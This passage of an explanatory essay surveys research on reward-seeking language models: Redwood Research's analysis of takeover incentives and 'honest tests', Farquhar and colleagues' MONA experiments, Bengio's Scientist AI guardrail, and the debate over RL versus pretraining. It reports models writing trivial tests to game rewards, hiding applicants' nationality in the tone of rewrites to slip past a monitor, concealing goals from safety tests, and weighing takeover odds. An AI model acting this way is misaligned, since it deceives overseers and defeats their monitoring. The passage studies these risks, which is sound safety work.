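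Højmark and colleagues warn that the model may have nothing to guide it when no reward is coming. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes this as a source of instability. A model that finds striking evidence that no reward is coming might fall back on other motives, or start to reflect on what it wants, with unpredictable results. If those other motives are good, the model may do better work when ungraded than when graded. If one copy instead settles on an ambitious goal, it could spread that goal to other copies through shared files or messages.

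Alternatively, the model may act as if a grader might be watching. Suppose it values approval at 1 and the effort saved by cutting corners at 0.3, and assigns probability $p$ to a grader checking its work. The expected value of careful work is then $p$, so the model cuts corners whenever $p$ is below 0.3. Another model ignores $p$ and always works as though a grader were checking.

Training favors the second model only if $p$ sometimes falls below 0.3 while a grader is checking, because the first model then loses reward. If $p$ never fell below 0.5 in training, both models earned the same reward, and they will first behave differently in use, when $p$ drops to 0.1. Redwood Research thinks the pressure toward always acting as if graded may be weak for this reason. Anthropic found that its models show less awareness of graders in deployment settings than in training, which suggests that $p$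 falls in deployment. A model that always behaves as if graded would be safer in ordinary use, though it would still do whatever it believed a flawed grader would accept.

The most dangerous possibility, and the closest to Cohen's conclusion, is that the model tries to secure approval permanently. Redwood Research doesn't think this follows from wanting reward on one episode, since that is an unambitious goal that people could satisfy with few resources. But the model would depend on people to keep satisfying it. Suppose it earns 0.99 per step by cooperating but estimates a 10 percent chance that people will cut it off and leave it with nothing. Cooperation is then worth about 0.89, so a takeover that would bring 1.0 becomes attractive once its chance of success exceeds about 89 percent. Redwood Research suggests that developers could raise this threshold by credibly promising the model most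 of what it wants, but it doesn't expect this to work at every level of capability.

A model that wants to stay in use would reach this point more easily and be harder to detect. Redwood Research describes an "honest test" where developers put a model in an isolated setting and truthfully offer it control of its own training. A model that cares only about reward on this episode should take the offer, even if it knows that the developers will then not release it. A model that wants to stay in use will refuse so that its goal stays hidden, as would Carlsmith's schemers.

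Cohen argued that a capable agent would pass any safety test by waiting for a real opportunity. The honest test shows how much this argument depends on a long horizon, because a model that cares only about the current episode has no reason to wait. But the test works only if the model believes the offer, and if developers train it against failing such tests, it may only learn to distrust the tests. Redwood Research is more concerned that developers under competitive pressure will keep training away whatever misbehavior they notice until only models that hide it remain.

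These possibilities all concern motives, but Redwood Research thinks the main near-term danger requires much less. A model that tries to do well only where someone can check will produce safety research that looks thorough but isn't. The same habit would hold back progress in making AI more capable less, because that progress is easier to measure. This reason to worry about reward-seeking assistants doesn't depend on long horizons, a takeover or the camera.

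### Rewarding only the steps an overseer approves

Farquhar and colleagues accept that training a model on the results of long plans gives it an incentive to manipulate its evaluation. They propose MONA as a remedy, the step-by-step approval method they tested on the grid with the camera. They also tried it on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, in two tasks with two steps each.

In the programming task, the model first wrote test cases for a problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A grader scored the test cases on whether they were correct, but not on how well they covered the problem. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct tests that were trivial to pass, such as tests that all had the same answer. It then earned high rewards for programs that failed a better set of tests the researchers had held back. With MONA, the model earned less reward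 but wrote better programs, although each step was scored in the same way. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had told the model that it was a bad programmer, and they think this affected what it learned in subtle ways.

In the other task, the model decided invented loan applications. The applicant's nationality always predicted the correct decision, while having money left over predicted it only 70 percent of the time. The model had to rewrite each application without the nationality and then decide from its own rewrite, and a monitor penalized any mention of nationality.

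The model trained in the ordinary way hardly ever set off the monitor, yet it scored higher than anyone could without knowing the nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the forms, its performance collapsed. It had learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its rewrites. In one pair, it described the same finances more gloomily for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without the nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference.

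When Farquhar and colleagues broke their own rule by basing approval on the later decision of a fixed copy of the model, the hidden signals returned, because the model learned to produce rewrites that influenced the copy. MONA also can't stop one-step cheating. In the programming task, a model could still write a program that looks up the expected answers, much as the agents in Vaid's experiments did.

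Redwood Research notes that MONA favors models that care only about their current action over models that care about the whole episode, although it may produce neither. If it produced the first kind, it would remove the long horizon that Cohen's argument needs. The difficulty is commercial, because OpenAI's long-running model is valuable for persisting on problems whose solutions nobody can foresee, and MONA loses the most performance on those problems.

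### A system that explains instead of acting

Bengio and colleagues accept Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's conclusion about reward maximizers and propose a more drastic remedy, a system called Scientist AI that isn't meant to maximize anything in the world. One part of the system generates theories that could explain the data, and the other answers questions by giving probabilities based on those theories.

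Such a system could help scientists form hypotheses and design experiments, and help researchers build more capable AI safely. It could also act as a guardrail for AI agents. Before an agent acts, the system would estimate the probability that the action will cause a given harm, and block the action if the probability is above a limit that people have set, such as one in 1,000.

The design tries to remove each route by which a predictor could come to have goals. Its training objective doesn't depend on what its answers do in the world, so it gets no reward for changing things. It has no lasting memory in which a plan could develop. A forecast can also make itself come true, for example by changing how people vote in an election. To prevent this, people can ask the system what would happen in a world where it didn't exist. Bengio and colleagues expect the system to become safer with more computing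 power, because its objective has a single best solution and more computation brings it closer. They say agents, by contrast, become more prone to deception as training increases.

This proposal addresses the reward argument, since a system that never receives reward for its effects on the world has no reward signal to secure. But the 2025 paper sets out a research plan, with no equations or working system. To be a good guardrail, a question-answerer needs to know a great deal about agents and deception, and the plan depends on keeping that knowledge separate from any tendency to act. Bengio and colleagues argue that this is possible, just as a person can model a chess player without playing. The guardrail would also have to estimate harm well enough to judge the plans of an agent that may be more capable than it is. Bengio's organization LawZero has continued in this direction with its paper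 on an honest predictor that has no preferences about outcomes.

### Do earlier dispositions matter more than reward?

The remedies assume that reward is the main influence on a model's goals. The opposing view is that an assistant's behavior comes mostly from the human writing it learned from and the instructions it receives, and that reinforcement learning only adjusts it. *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* argues that nearly all the reward functions in current use will eventually produce AI that pretends to be cooperative, but it extends that claim to future language models on the condition that their competence comes "overwhelmingly from RL rather than from pretraining".

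The best evidence for the opposing view in these experiments came from a mistake. In one run of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so the model earned reward for mentioning nationality. The model trained in the ordinary way still didn't mention it, and still hid it in the tone of its rewrites. The researchers think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before reinforcement learning, so it rarely tried the behavior that would have earned more reward. This is what we would expect if Pope's objection to Wei Dai is right.

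Inoculation prompting supports the same conclusion, since telling a model that it may cheat changes what it learns from the same reward. Different developers' models also behaved differently in the peer-cheating experiments, where Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test every time. This is weaker evidence, because developers also use reward to shape a model's character.

But the loan model still used nationality, which the reward for correct decisions favored, even though it was reluctant to name it. Its earlier training seems to have affected how it earned the reward more than whether it did. The character a model acquires in training also isn't necessarily protective, since it may include its own motives to cheat.

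The balance between the two influences depends on how much reinforcement learning a model receives. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase as companies scale it up, because working out what a grader will reward helps with so many different tasks. The o3 checkpoints they studied all started from the same pretrained network, so the growing attention to the grader came from reinforcement learning and not from the pretraining text.
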